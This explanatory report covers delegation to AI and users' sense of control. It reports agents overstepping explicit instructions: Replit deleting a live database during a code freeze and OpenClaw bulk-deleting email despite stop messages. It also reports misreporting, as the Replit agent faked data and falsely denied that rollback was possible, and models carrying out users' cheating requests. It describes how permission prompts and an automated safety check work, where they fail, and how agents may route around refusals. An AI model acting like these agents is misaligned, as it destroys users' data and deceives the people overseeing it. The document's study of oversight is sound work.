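Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of cheating, since people want to see themselves as honest and want others to see them that way. Someone who writes the rule "if the roll is 1, report 6" has spelled out the lie, which probably feels much like telling it. Someone who turns a dial towards profit gets the same false report without having to ask for a lie. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Köbis gives the example of a tax tool that under-reports a person's income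 because it is "just following your goals".

A less likely explanation is that people really didn't know what the machine would do. When the researchers showed the sets of training data to a separate group of people, the group's most common prediction of the machine's behaviour was correct for every set.

Vagueness can't explain the whole drop, because honesty fell from 95% to 75% even with explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. Writing a rule once, before any particular roll, may feel less like lying than entering false numbers one at a time. The very low figure for goals may understate honesty, since only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest and a person who set it carelessly would usually have counted as a cheat.

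The natural-language results are the most relevant to chat, and they are less worrying than the dial results. The people who wrote the instructions classified about 25% of them as asking for some cheating, the same share as with explicit rules. Other people who read the instructions classified 40% that way, mainly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. People can be as vague in a chat as with a dial, but they have to find the words themselves, whereas the dial offered "maximize profit" as a ready-made option.

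The second study also measured willingness to delegate. About half of the people in every group chose to use the program: 53% with explicit rules, 51% with training data and 50% with a goal. The researchers had expected more people to use it when they could instruct it vaguely. Vagueness changed what people asked the program to do but didn't make them more willing to use it. In the natural-language study, 74% said they would rather do such a task themselves in future.

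### Openly dishonest instructions

Köbis and colleagues then gave the written instructions to 975 people and to language models and compared what they did. The human agents earned more if they reported what the writer wanted. In a second version, which used taxes, 695 people earned money by sorting numbers and wrote instructions for reporting their income, 35% of which would go to the Red Cross.

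Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. Language models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. In the die-roll task, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time.

People asked for only slightly more cheating from machines than from other people. Their die-roll requests showed no clear difference, and in the tax task they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%. The agents differed more in how often they complied. Of every 100 people who wrote die-roll instructions, about 15 asked for full cheating. At the rates above, human agents would carry out 4 to 6 of those requests and a language model about 14. A dishonest user therefore had more actual control over a language model than over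 a person.

The researchers also tested three warnings, placing each either in the models' standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. One said that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity, another that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third that the model was not permitted to misreport rolls under any circumstances.

GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating when given any of the warnings. The other three models, all newer, mostly stopped only when the outright prohibition came at the end of the user's message. A company could add this prohibition automatically, but it would need a different one for each task. Software that compared each report with the roll could block false reports.

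These models date from 2023 and 2024. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models, several of them newer, in a scenario where protecting a company's profits meant covering up fraud and violence. Twelve followed the criminal instructions in at least half of the runs, and seven did so every time. The other four, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resisted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost always agreed to misreport die rolls, so a model that refuses to hide a violent crime may still help with small lies.

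### Choosing who gets a donation

People who delegate cheating may simply want the money it earns. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, removed this motive in two experiments with 5,639 people. Participants chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net to protect one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children, and the choice did not affect their own pay. They could make the choice themselves or leave it to a randomly assigned delegate, either an AI or another participant.

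In the first experiment, 17% of participants delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the other person. In the second, which used broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Earlier research found that people dislike machines making moral decisions, but much of it asked them to judge hypothetical cases as observers. In these experiments, participants faced the decision themselves, and those who found it very difficult were more likely to delegate it (41%) than those who found it very easy (17%).

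Participants in the second experiment also rated their responsibility on a 5-point scale. Their score was the average of their ratings for how responsible they wanted to be, how responsible they felt and how morally obligated they felt.

| Available delegate | Kept the decision | Delegated it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 3.97 | 3.21 | 0.76 |
| AI | 4.13 | 3.13 | 1.00 |

Hüholt concludes that people who delegate a decision feel less responsible for it than people who keep it, especially when the delegate is an AI. But the gap is larger with an AI mostly because people who kept the decision felt more responsible when the alternative was an AI rather than a person. Those who delegated gave similar ratings whether they had delegated to an AI or a person. Hüholt also notes that the direction of causation is unclear, since people who already feel less responsible may delegate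 more.

People's stated reasons in the first experiment also count against the idea that they prefer delegating to an AI because it relieves them of responsibility. Of the 68 people who delegated to the AI, 13 said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 12 of the 27 who delegated to a person. The AI's main advantage was that 30 people expected it to make a better decision, while only one said this of the human delegate.

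Hüholt suspects that this belief is partly an excuse. When the available delegate was an AI, people rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 if the donation was real and 2.63 if it was hypothetical. When the delegate was a person, they rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. People seem to have thought slightly better of the AI when they could use it to avoid a real decision. The researchers had trained the AI on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, but they told people nothing about how it worked, so people had little basis for any opinion of it.

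The experiments did not measure felt control, but they show that people will delegate to an AI even when they cannot instruct it, correct it or find out what it has chosen.

People may also want to avoid others' judgment. In the economic games in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), participants delegated 42% of their decisions to an AI when others could not see the delegation, and 38% when others could.

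### Feeling less control beside a virtual partner

If an AI that can act makes people feel less responsible, it may do so by making them feel less in control. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) measured how much control people felt in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*. Participants had to stop a growing circle before it turned red, when they would lose the most points. In some rounds they worked alone, and in others a virtual partner called Bobby could also stop the circle. After each round, participants rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100.

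In the first experiment, 123 people rated their control at 69 when they worked alone and 63 when they worked with Bobby, counting only rounds in which they stopped the circle themselves. In the second, with 102 people, the ratings were 72 and 62. When Bobby only watched, the rating was 70, so the drop came from Bobby's ability to act. *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) reports that participants felt less responsible, but the researchers had asked them only about control.

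The lower ratings don't show that people underestimated their control, because the ratings may have been accurate. If a person working alone did nothing, the circle always turned red. Bobby was programmed to step in on 30% of rounds, so the circle was less likely to turn red when the person did nothing. By the measure used in the button experiments, this reduced a person's control over whether the circle turned red from 1 to about 0.7.

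A less direct measure suggested the opposite. People tend to perceive the time between an action and its effect as shorter when they caused the effect, and Le and colleagues found that this interval seemed shorter to participants with Bobby than alone. The researchers interpret this as a sign of a stronger automatic sense of having acted, though psychologists disagree about whether the measure captures that.

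It is also unclear what kind of partner reduces felt control. *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners* reports that people felt less control with a partner, whether they believed it was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. But in an earlier experiment that Le and colleagues describe, a robot reduced felt control and a mechanical pump did not. None of these partners took instructions, so a chat agent that acts on the user's requests might affect felt control differently.

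### Controlling the goal but not the means

People who could adjust a model's forecasts were more willing to use it. With moral decisions, more control could have the opposite effect. If people delegate these decisions to feel less responsible, and they feel responsible for what they control, an interface that makes them feel more in control should make delegating less attractive.

People could avoid this conflict by feeling in control of the goal but not responsible for the means. The dial in the die-roll experiment allowed this. It set the total that the program would report, and the program changed rolls at random until they added up to that total. Participants fully controlled how much money the cheating earned them but had no say in which rolls the program misreported. Anyone who attributed the cheating to the program would have had a negative control gap.

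In the first two studies, Köbis and colleagues asked participants to rate separately their control over the process and over the outcome, and to rate how guilty and responsible they felt. They could not clearly interpret the ratings of guilt and responsibility. The experiment therefore shows that people cheat more when they can set a vague goal, but it does not show that they feel less responsible for cheating.

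People seem to feel responsible at least for what they explicitly order. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) let people earn €0.05 each time they ordered a mildly painful electric shock to another participant. When people were free to decide, they rated their responsibility at 82% if a robot carried out the order and 81% if a human did. They ordered about 24 of a possible 60 shocks in both cases. When they only passed on the experimenter's orders, the rating fell to 56%. The analysis covered just 38 people, but it showed no sign that people feel less responsible for a specific harm they chose to order when a machine carries it out.

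In *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing an automated system felt less responsible when they could select only one action than when they could select two, four or six. A user who can only approve an agent's proposal may likewise feel that the decision was not really theirs.

Within a few chat messages, a user can give a specific order, set a vague goal and approve a proposal. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a conceptual paper on advice from language models, argues that a user can say both "I only used a tool" and "it was my decision". The traveller could take credit for getting the refund and still blame the agent for the story about the father's death.

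Researchers could test whether people feel this way by having some participants tell an agent exactly what to do and others give it only a goal, while making sure the agent did the same thing for both groups. They would then ask about control and responsibility separately for the result and for the method, and count how many people chose to delegate again.

Other people may not accept the distinction. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), when a human and an AI both intended a harmful outcome, observers thought the human had contributed more to causing it, even if the AI's action came closer to the harm. According to *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people hold the human more responsible because they see the AI as constrained by its assigned role. However, Hüholt cites an earlier experiment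 in which people punished a bad outcome less if the decision-maker had delegated to a machine rather than a person. An airline that discovered the lie about the father's death might therefore blame the traveller more than the traveller expects, or accept that the agent made it up.

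## Two incidents in which agents broke instructions given in chat

The students who used OpenClaw had no chance to stop the email they regretted. But in two widely reported incidents, people explicitly told an agent to wait for permission, and it deleted their data anyway. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, lost a company database in July 2025, and Summer Yue, who worked on alignment at Meta, lost more than 200 emails in February 2026. We can't tell from these incidents how often such failures happen, because people are more likely to post about a deleted inbox than about an agent that waited as asked. Nobody measured how much control Lemkin and Yue felt they had, so we can only infer it from what they wrote and what they left the agents free to do.

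### Replit and the code freeze

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was building an app for it with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software that users describe in a chat. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) follows his posts day by day. On July 12 he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. By July 17 he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood and had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days. The next day he complained that the agent was inventing data and reports to hide bugs.

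Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that the agent should change nothing. His instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. SFist (2025) adds that he had told the agent to show him all proposed changes first. The freeze was only an instruction rather than a setting, although Fortune (2025) describes it as a protective measure. An undated account by SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce a true freeze.

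It is less clear how often he repeated the order. Lemkin said in a video that he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this". The Register reports this remark alongside a different failure, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. According to SaaStr's account, however, the eleven warnings were about the freeze.

The agent had direct access to the app's live records because Replit then used a single database for both testing and live data. SaaStr's team had assumed there were two. Lemkin was away when the agent deleted the records, so he couldn't tell it to stop. He came back to find them gone, according to a Fast Company article excerpted in blogs.ua.es' *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The records covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

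When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run commands without permission and had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model generates explanations of its past actions the same way it generates any other text, and they can be plausible but false.

The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the database because it had destroyed every version. On July 19 he reported that Replit's rollback function had worked. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, already described a rollback that reverses database changes. Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data and Fast Company credits Replit. Both may be right, since he used Replit's tool.

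Lemkin therefore misjudged his control twice, in opposite directions. He first overestimated it (a positive gap) when he declared the freeze, well before the agent deleted anything. His message may have made changes less likely, but it could not prevent them. This gap was more dangerous because he did not know that the agent could reach live records. He then underestimated his control (a negative gap) after the deletion. He could have restored the data at once, but he believed the agent when it told him he couldn't. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged its answer.

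He was using Replit again on July 19. On July 20 he wrote that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in such apps, and seconds later, in his first exchange of the day, the agent violated another freeze. He still kept using it for a while. By then he can hardly have felt in control of the agent, so something else must have kept him delegating to it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for testing and live data, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to a changelog dated August 1 (Replit, 2025), the agent also gained access to the company's documentation, which should make it less likely to give users false information about restoring data. In Replit's current design, the agent works on the test database and, for most apps, can read live data only through a read-only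 copy. A user who types a freeze instruction today has much more protection than Lemkin had, but most of it comes from database permissions that apply even without the instruction. According to SaaStr's account, the planning mode still isn't an enforced freeze.

### OpenClaw and the inbox

Yue, the user in the second incident, was director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to TechBriefly (2026). Her field was getting AI systems to do what people intend, so inexperience with AI can't explain the incident. She ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone. OpenClaw could search and delete her Gmail messages.

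The agent had done well on a small "toy" inbox for weeks. Yue then asked it to look at her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about what followed and describes her screenshot of the chat.

The agent started deleting email in bulk. One command included the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, and she had to run to the Mac mini to stop it.

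TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says "hundreds". The reported loss grew as the story spread, and a speaker at a technology conference said the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). The agent mentioned trashing the messages, and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so she could probably have recovered much of it.

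The agent later apologised and promised, "It won't happen again", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Like Yue's original instruction, the promise was only text in a conversation, so it offered no more protection.

Yue believes that her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which the software replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary, and that the summary left out her instruction. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* presents this as her belief rather than an established cause, but it is consistent with the same setup having worked on a small inbox.

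If Yue is right, she lost control of the agent at the moment of compaction but still felt in control. Until then, her confidence was reasonable, because the agent had followed the same kind of instruction for weeks. But her test could not have exposed the problem, because the toy inbox held too little text to trigger compaction. She later called this a "rookie mistake".

She had not meant to delegate the deletions, but she connected her real inbox to an agent that could delete email and relied on a one-sentence instruction to stop it from doing so. An inflated sense of control might encourage this kind of decision. According to Slashdot's summary, she did it because the agent had earned her trust on the test inbox, so a belief in its competence may explain her choice as well as a belief that she could control it. Giving the agent permission to read messages but not delete them would have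 prevented the deletions.

### How an instruction drops out

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation approaches the limit, OpenClaw uses a model to summarise the older messages and keeps the recent ones word for word. *Compaction*, in OpenClaw's current documentation, explains that the full history stays on disk and only the text given to the model changes.

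A user who scrolls up can therefore still read an instruction that the model no longer receives. In the Lisbon example, suppose the agent reads hundreds of pages of fares after the fourth message, and the software then summarises the conversation as "Boston to Lisbon, morning departure, no overnight connection". The traveller still sees "the ticket must be refundable" on the screen, but that message no longer affects which ticket the agent buys.

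OpenClaw now does more to preserve instructions. It copies the user's current request into the summary and checks the finished summary for missing requests. If the history is too long to summarise in full, it reserves a quarter of the summariser's 160,000-character input, about 40,000 characters, for the user's older messages and cuts each one to at most 2,000.

These safeguards can still fail. If repeated attempts do not produce a good summary, OpenClaw uses the best one available and warns the user that details may be missing. If the summariser runs out of time mid-task, the software may drop older messages without summarising them, and no notice appears in the chat. The user would then have less control over the agent without feeling any loss of it.

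A likelier explanation than compaction for the Replit deletion is that other text in front of the model, such as error messages, query results and a request for a working app, outweighed the instruction. Compaction probably was not the cause, because the agent could still cite the freeze when Lemkin questioned it, and it broke the July 20 freeze in the first exchange of the day.

### When a stop message arrives too late

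Typing "stop" feels like pressing a brake, but whether it works depends on when the software delivers the message. OpenClaw's documentation describes several modes:

- In "steer" mode, the model receives a new message after the commands it has already issued finish running.
- In "followup" and "collect" modes, the message waits until the whole task is over.
- In "interrupt" mode, a new message ends the task immediately.

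A copy of the documentation stored in April 2026 by openskynet, a project derived from OpenClaw, lists "collect" as the default. Yue's setting is unknown, but if it was "collect", the model would have received "Stop don't do anything" only after it had finished with her inbox.

Steer mode might not have saved her emails either, because according to OpenClaw, ordinary steering does not interrupt a command that is already running. One of the agent's comments in Yue's chat read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If the command it accompanied was a loop, it could have deleted everything before the model read any new message. The screenshot alone does not show whether the model received her messages and carried on or did not receive them in time.

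The day after Yue's post, OpenClaw's developers had a partial remedy in a test version. They had added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that abort a task. The software recognises these phrases itself, so stopping no longer depends on how the model interprets them. The release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) do not name Yue, but they give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example.

However, the phrase must be the entire message. "Do not do that" would now work, but "do not do that to the emails from my bank" presumably would not, though a user would expect the more specific order to work at least as well. The notes describe an expansion of the list, so some shorter phrase might already have worked for Yue, had she known it. Replit now provides a Stop button, which does not depend on wording. A message typed in Replit normally waits for the agent to finish its turn, unless the user moves it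 forward.

### Measuring how far users can steer

Controlled tests show that typed instructions can become less effective even when the model still has the whole conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues gave language models the same tasks either in one complete message or in pieces over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models often guessed at missing details early, then kept their guesses after the user had supplied the real ones. People usually give instructions in pieces when they plan a trip.

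Vafa and colleagues (2025) measured control more directly in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*. They asked people to get a model to reproduce something it had already produced. Since the model was capable of producing it, a failure meant that people could not steer the model well enough. People did poorly with both image and text models. Letting them steer an image model with pictures instead of words improved the results more than twofold, which suggests that words are a rather imprecise way to control a model.

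Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested whether a user can change direction with newer models. Each model first spent ten rounds advising a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. In most runs, the executive leaned towards keeping Alex out, then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In the others, the executive came to regret the removal, then asked for an announcement that ruled out Alex's return. In a second scenario, a founder planned to take a company public, then changed course during the conversation and asked for an email telling the board that the company would stay private.

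| Model | Wrote the message about Alex | Made unrequested changes to it | Correctly told the board the company would stay private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 of 26 | 0 of 15 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 of 34 | 7 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 of 44 | 1 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 of 44 | 1 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 | 0 of 15 |

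Yang also gave five of the models, all except Gemini, the requests about Alex without any earlier conversation, and they wrote the message in all 130 runs. After the ten rounds of advice, they wrote it in 153 of 225 runs (68%). The conversation had therefore reduced the user's control over the result.

Claude had the worst figure, but its failures were probably not the most dangerous. In 38 of the 41, it asked the user to explain or reconsider before it would write anything. The executive had given no reason for the change of mind, so a human assistant might have asked too, and the user would at least know that the message hadn't been written. Changes that a user might miss are more troubling. DeepSeek almost always wrote the message but often added apologies or self-blame that nobody had requested. In 13 of 15 runs of the board scenario, GPT-5.4 wrote an email announcing a pause or delay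 in going public rather than a decision to stay private. A founder who skimmed it could easily think GPT-5.4 had followed the instruction.

Always giving priority to the newest text would not fix both this problem and Yue's. Yang's executive wanted a new instruction to override the earlier conversation, whereas Yue needed an old one to remain in force throughout. Yang also describes a programmer who wanted to learn and so told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. The assistant later refused a request for complete code for that reason, and the programmer was delighted. A model has to infer from the conversation which instructions the user means to last.

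Yang then tested what people do when an assistant changes their decision. In an imaginary investment scenario, 360 people used an AI, whose replies Yang had scripted, to help them write a letter supporting a startup. They later decided to withdraw their money and asked for a cancellation letter. The assistant wrote that letter for 60 of them, and 53 sent it. Another 60 received a letter that only suspended the investment. They could read it in full, ask for changes or choose not to send it, but 45 sent it and only seven sent a cancellation.

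The people who received the wrong letter did not see the assistant as resisting them. On a 7-point scale, they rated how much it had questioned their decision at 2.57, compared with 2.52 among people who received the right letter. They could have corrected the substitution when they approved the text before it went out, but most did not. Yang could not determine whether they had noticed the change before sending the letter.

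Some of the 45 people who sent the wrong letter may have been happy with a suspension. Afterwards, 34 of them said they wanted to suspend, as did 43% of the people who received the correct letter. The other 11 who sent the wrong letter still said they wanted to cancel, although their letter kept the investment open. Yang did not ask how much control people felt they had, but these 11 are the most likely to have overestimated it.

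## Permission prompts in a coding agent

Yang's investors had one letter to check, but a programmer who uses a coding agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day, often in the middle of other work. Anthropic has published detailed figures on how people respond to these requests in Claude Code, and in August 2026 it began replacing the requests, by default, with an automated check of each action. The figures show how often people stop an agent when they should, but Anthropic did not ask how much control they felt they had. Researchers did ask this in a smaller experiment with people outside the software industry.

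### From asking the user to asking a second model

In Claude Code's original default, now called Manual mode, the agent can read files freely but must ask before most actions that change a file, run a command or use the network. The user approves or refuses each action, or tells the software to stop asking about similar ones. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes several alternatives, including these:

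| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files |
| Accept edits | Read and edit files, and run common commands such as moving a file |
| Plan | Read files and explore, but edit nothing until the user accepts a plan |
| Auto | Everything, subject to an automated check |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no check |

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as an optional preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team subscriptions would start in auto mode from August 14. Later versions start in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

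In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any fixed rules the user has set. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, because programmers can usually undo such edits. Most other actions go to a second language model, which judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user asked for it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model first makes a quick judgment that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it checks the action again with step-by-step reasoning, which clears most false alarms. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could hide instructions.

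When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

Auto mode gives typed instructions more force than they had in the Replit and OpenClaw incidents. If the user writes "don't push", its check blocks attempts to send code to a shared server. But the check looks for such limits in the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost if compaction removes the message containing it. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

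Permission typed in chat may also do less than a user expects. Telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite the project's shared history) has no effect unless the user names the version of the code to overwrite. Asking Claude in chat to switch permission modes doesn't work.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The figure was 93% in an earlier count. The company thinks many people click through the prompts by reflex.

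The approval rate alone doesn't show how well users review actions. Suppose that 1 in every 100 prompts is for an action the user should refuse. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%, which is more than users approve now. Someone who approves 97 out of 100 might refuse the bad action and two harmless ones, or refuse three harmless ones and approve the bad one. The automated check also approves almost all harmless actions, blocking only 0.4% of them in a test on 10,000 actions from the work of Anthropic's employees.

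Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents. This suggests that they read what the agent shows them when it is worth reading. However, people often reject a plan because they want a different design, and Claude Code invites them to say what to change, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. In the experiment on bookings and payments, people trusted faulty plans about as much as sound ones.

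Plans also tell the reader more than most prompts do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that approval prompts in commercial products mostly show a bare command on a single line (2026). A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, for example, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this example in an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of the mishaps. In 80 of them, people had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not told them enough to judge the action. (Some reports involved both.)

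Many Claude Code users have turned off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice let the agent do almost anything. 62% of users had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments.

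These users delegated the approvals as well as the work. In the forecasting experiments, people became more willing to use a model when they could adjust its predictions. Claude Code's users could veto almost every action, and many gave up that power, apparently because using it was tedious. People may therefore delegate more when a little control reassures them, but also when constant demands to exercise control wear them out.

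### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

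Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. By subtraction, testers and the check both stopped 137 commands (143 − 6), and neither stopped 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
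|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the check to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 76 percentage points more than the testers alone but only 0.6 points more than the check alone, and adding the testers to the check would have meant a prompt for every action.

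The testers also refused only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If they had been equally likely to refuse both, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Some commands were probably hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous, so adding a second reviewer helps less than you would expect from their separate success rates.

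Testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Researchers call this decline approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention to requests as they approve more of them. The automated check did equally well at any point in a session. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the swapped prompt at random. If it did not, some of the decline may reflect differences between people, since those who clicked through prompts quickly would also have reached 50 sooner.

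The experiment is strong evidence that a prompt can fail to produce effective oversight, but weaker evidence of how often it fails in ordinary work. The testers weren't risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a programmer whose company's data is at stake. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful or reassured them that nothing could go wrong. Anthropic sells the product and benefits from longer sessions with fewer interruptions, so an independent replication would be valuable. Its results would have to be very different to reverse the comparison, because testers who caught four times as many commands would still have done much worse than the check.

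The commands in the experiment were also clearly dangerous. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help, the check missed about nine (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" is asking the agent to tidy a proposed code change but has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history.

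Anthropic collected some of those 52 cases because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people had caught dangers subtler than the testers' swapped command, possibly including some that the check missed. Anthropic acknowledged that switching from careful review of every action to auto mode was "arguably a regression" and did not recommend it for high-stakes systems. The check now runs on a newer model, so the 17% may be out of date, but the company still advises users to review important changes to live systems themselves.

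### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only those from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A language model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant serious damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's database.

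Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least grade 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests that the advantage of the automated check extends beyond artificial tests. Looking only at flagged sessions is a serious weakness, though, because the two modes may be flagged at different rates. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto sessions. At the reported rates, about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto sessions in every 10,000 would be flagged and contain such harm, making auto mode slightly worse.

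Users also chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks actions by hand when the agent can change live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because more of them involve systems where serious harm is possible. A model's grades may also be wrong, particularly about what a user meant to authorise. Randomly assigning users to a mode would remove self-selection, but researchers would still need to count harm across all sessions.

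### How carefully programmers think they review

Programmers say they pay more attention to permission prompts than the swapped-prompt experiment suggests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents such as Claude Code and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default.

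If half of Anthropic's testers had read every prompt carefully, far more than 13.6% should have noticed a clearly dangerous command. Programmers may be more careful with their own work than testers are with someone else's, or they may overestimate how much they read, which would give them false confidence that they can stop the agent in time. Nobody has yet asked the same people how attentive they are and then tested them.

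Of the programmers surveyed, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but kept seeing similar requests, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding not to read anything. Most of those surveyed (76.6%) said they took more care when the agent requested permission to write or delete files or gain more privileges. This would help only if they noticed that a request was risky, which the testers mostly failed to do.

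*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that in another small group, only 3 of 16 people said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. It also tests a partial remedy, a tool that limits each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary, such as one folder, so that people can dismiss a prompt without giving the agent unlimited permission.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as evidence of a preference. Software trained on a user's past approvals might mainly learn which requests the user was too tired or rushed to read, then start approving similar requests automatically.

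Refusing a request can be ambiguous too. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. Agents often look for another route after a refusal, and Claude Code's auto mode encourages the agent to look for a safer one. Even a person who reads every prompt carefully may think that clicking "no" rules out a goal when it rules out only one way of reaching it.

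### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People who approve fewer of a coding agent's actions may still be supervising it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. They may have switched from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

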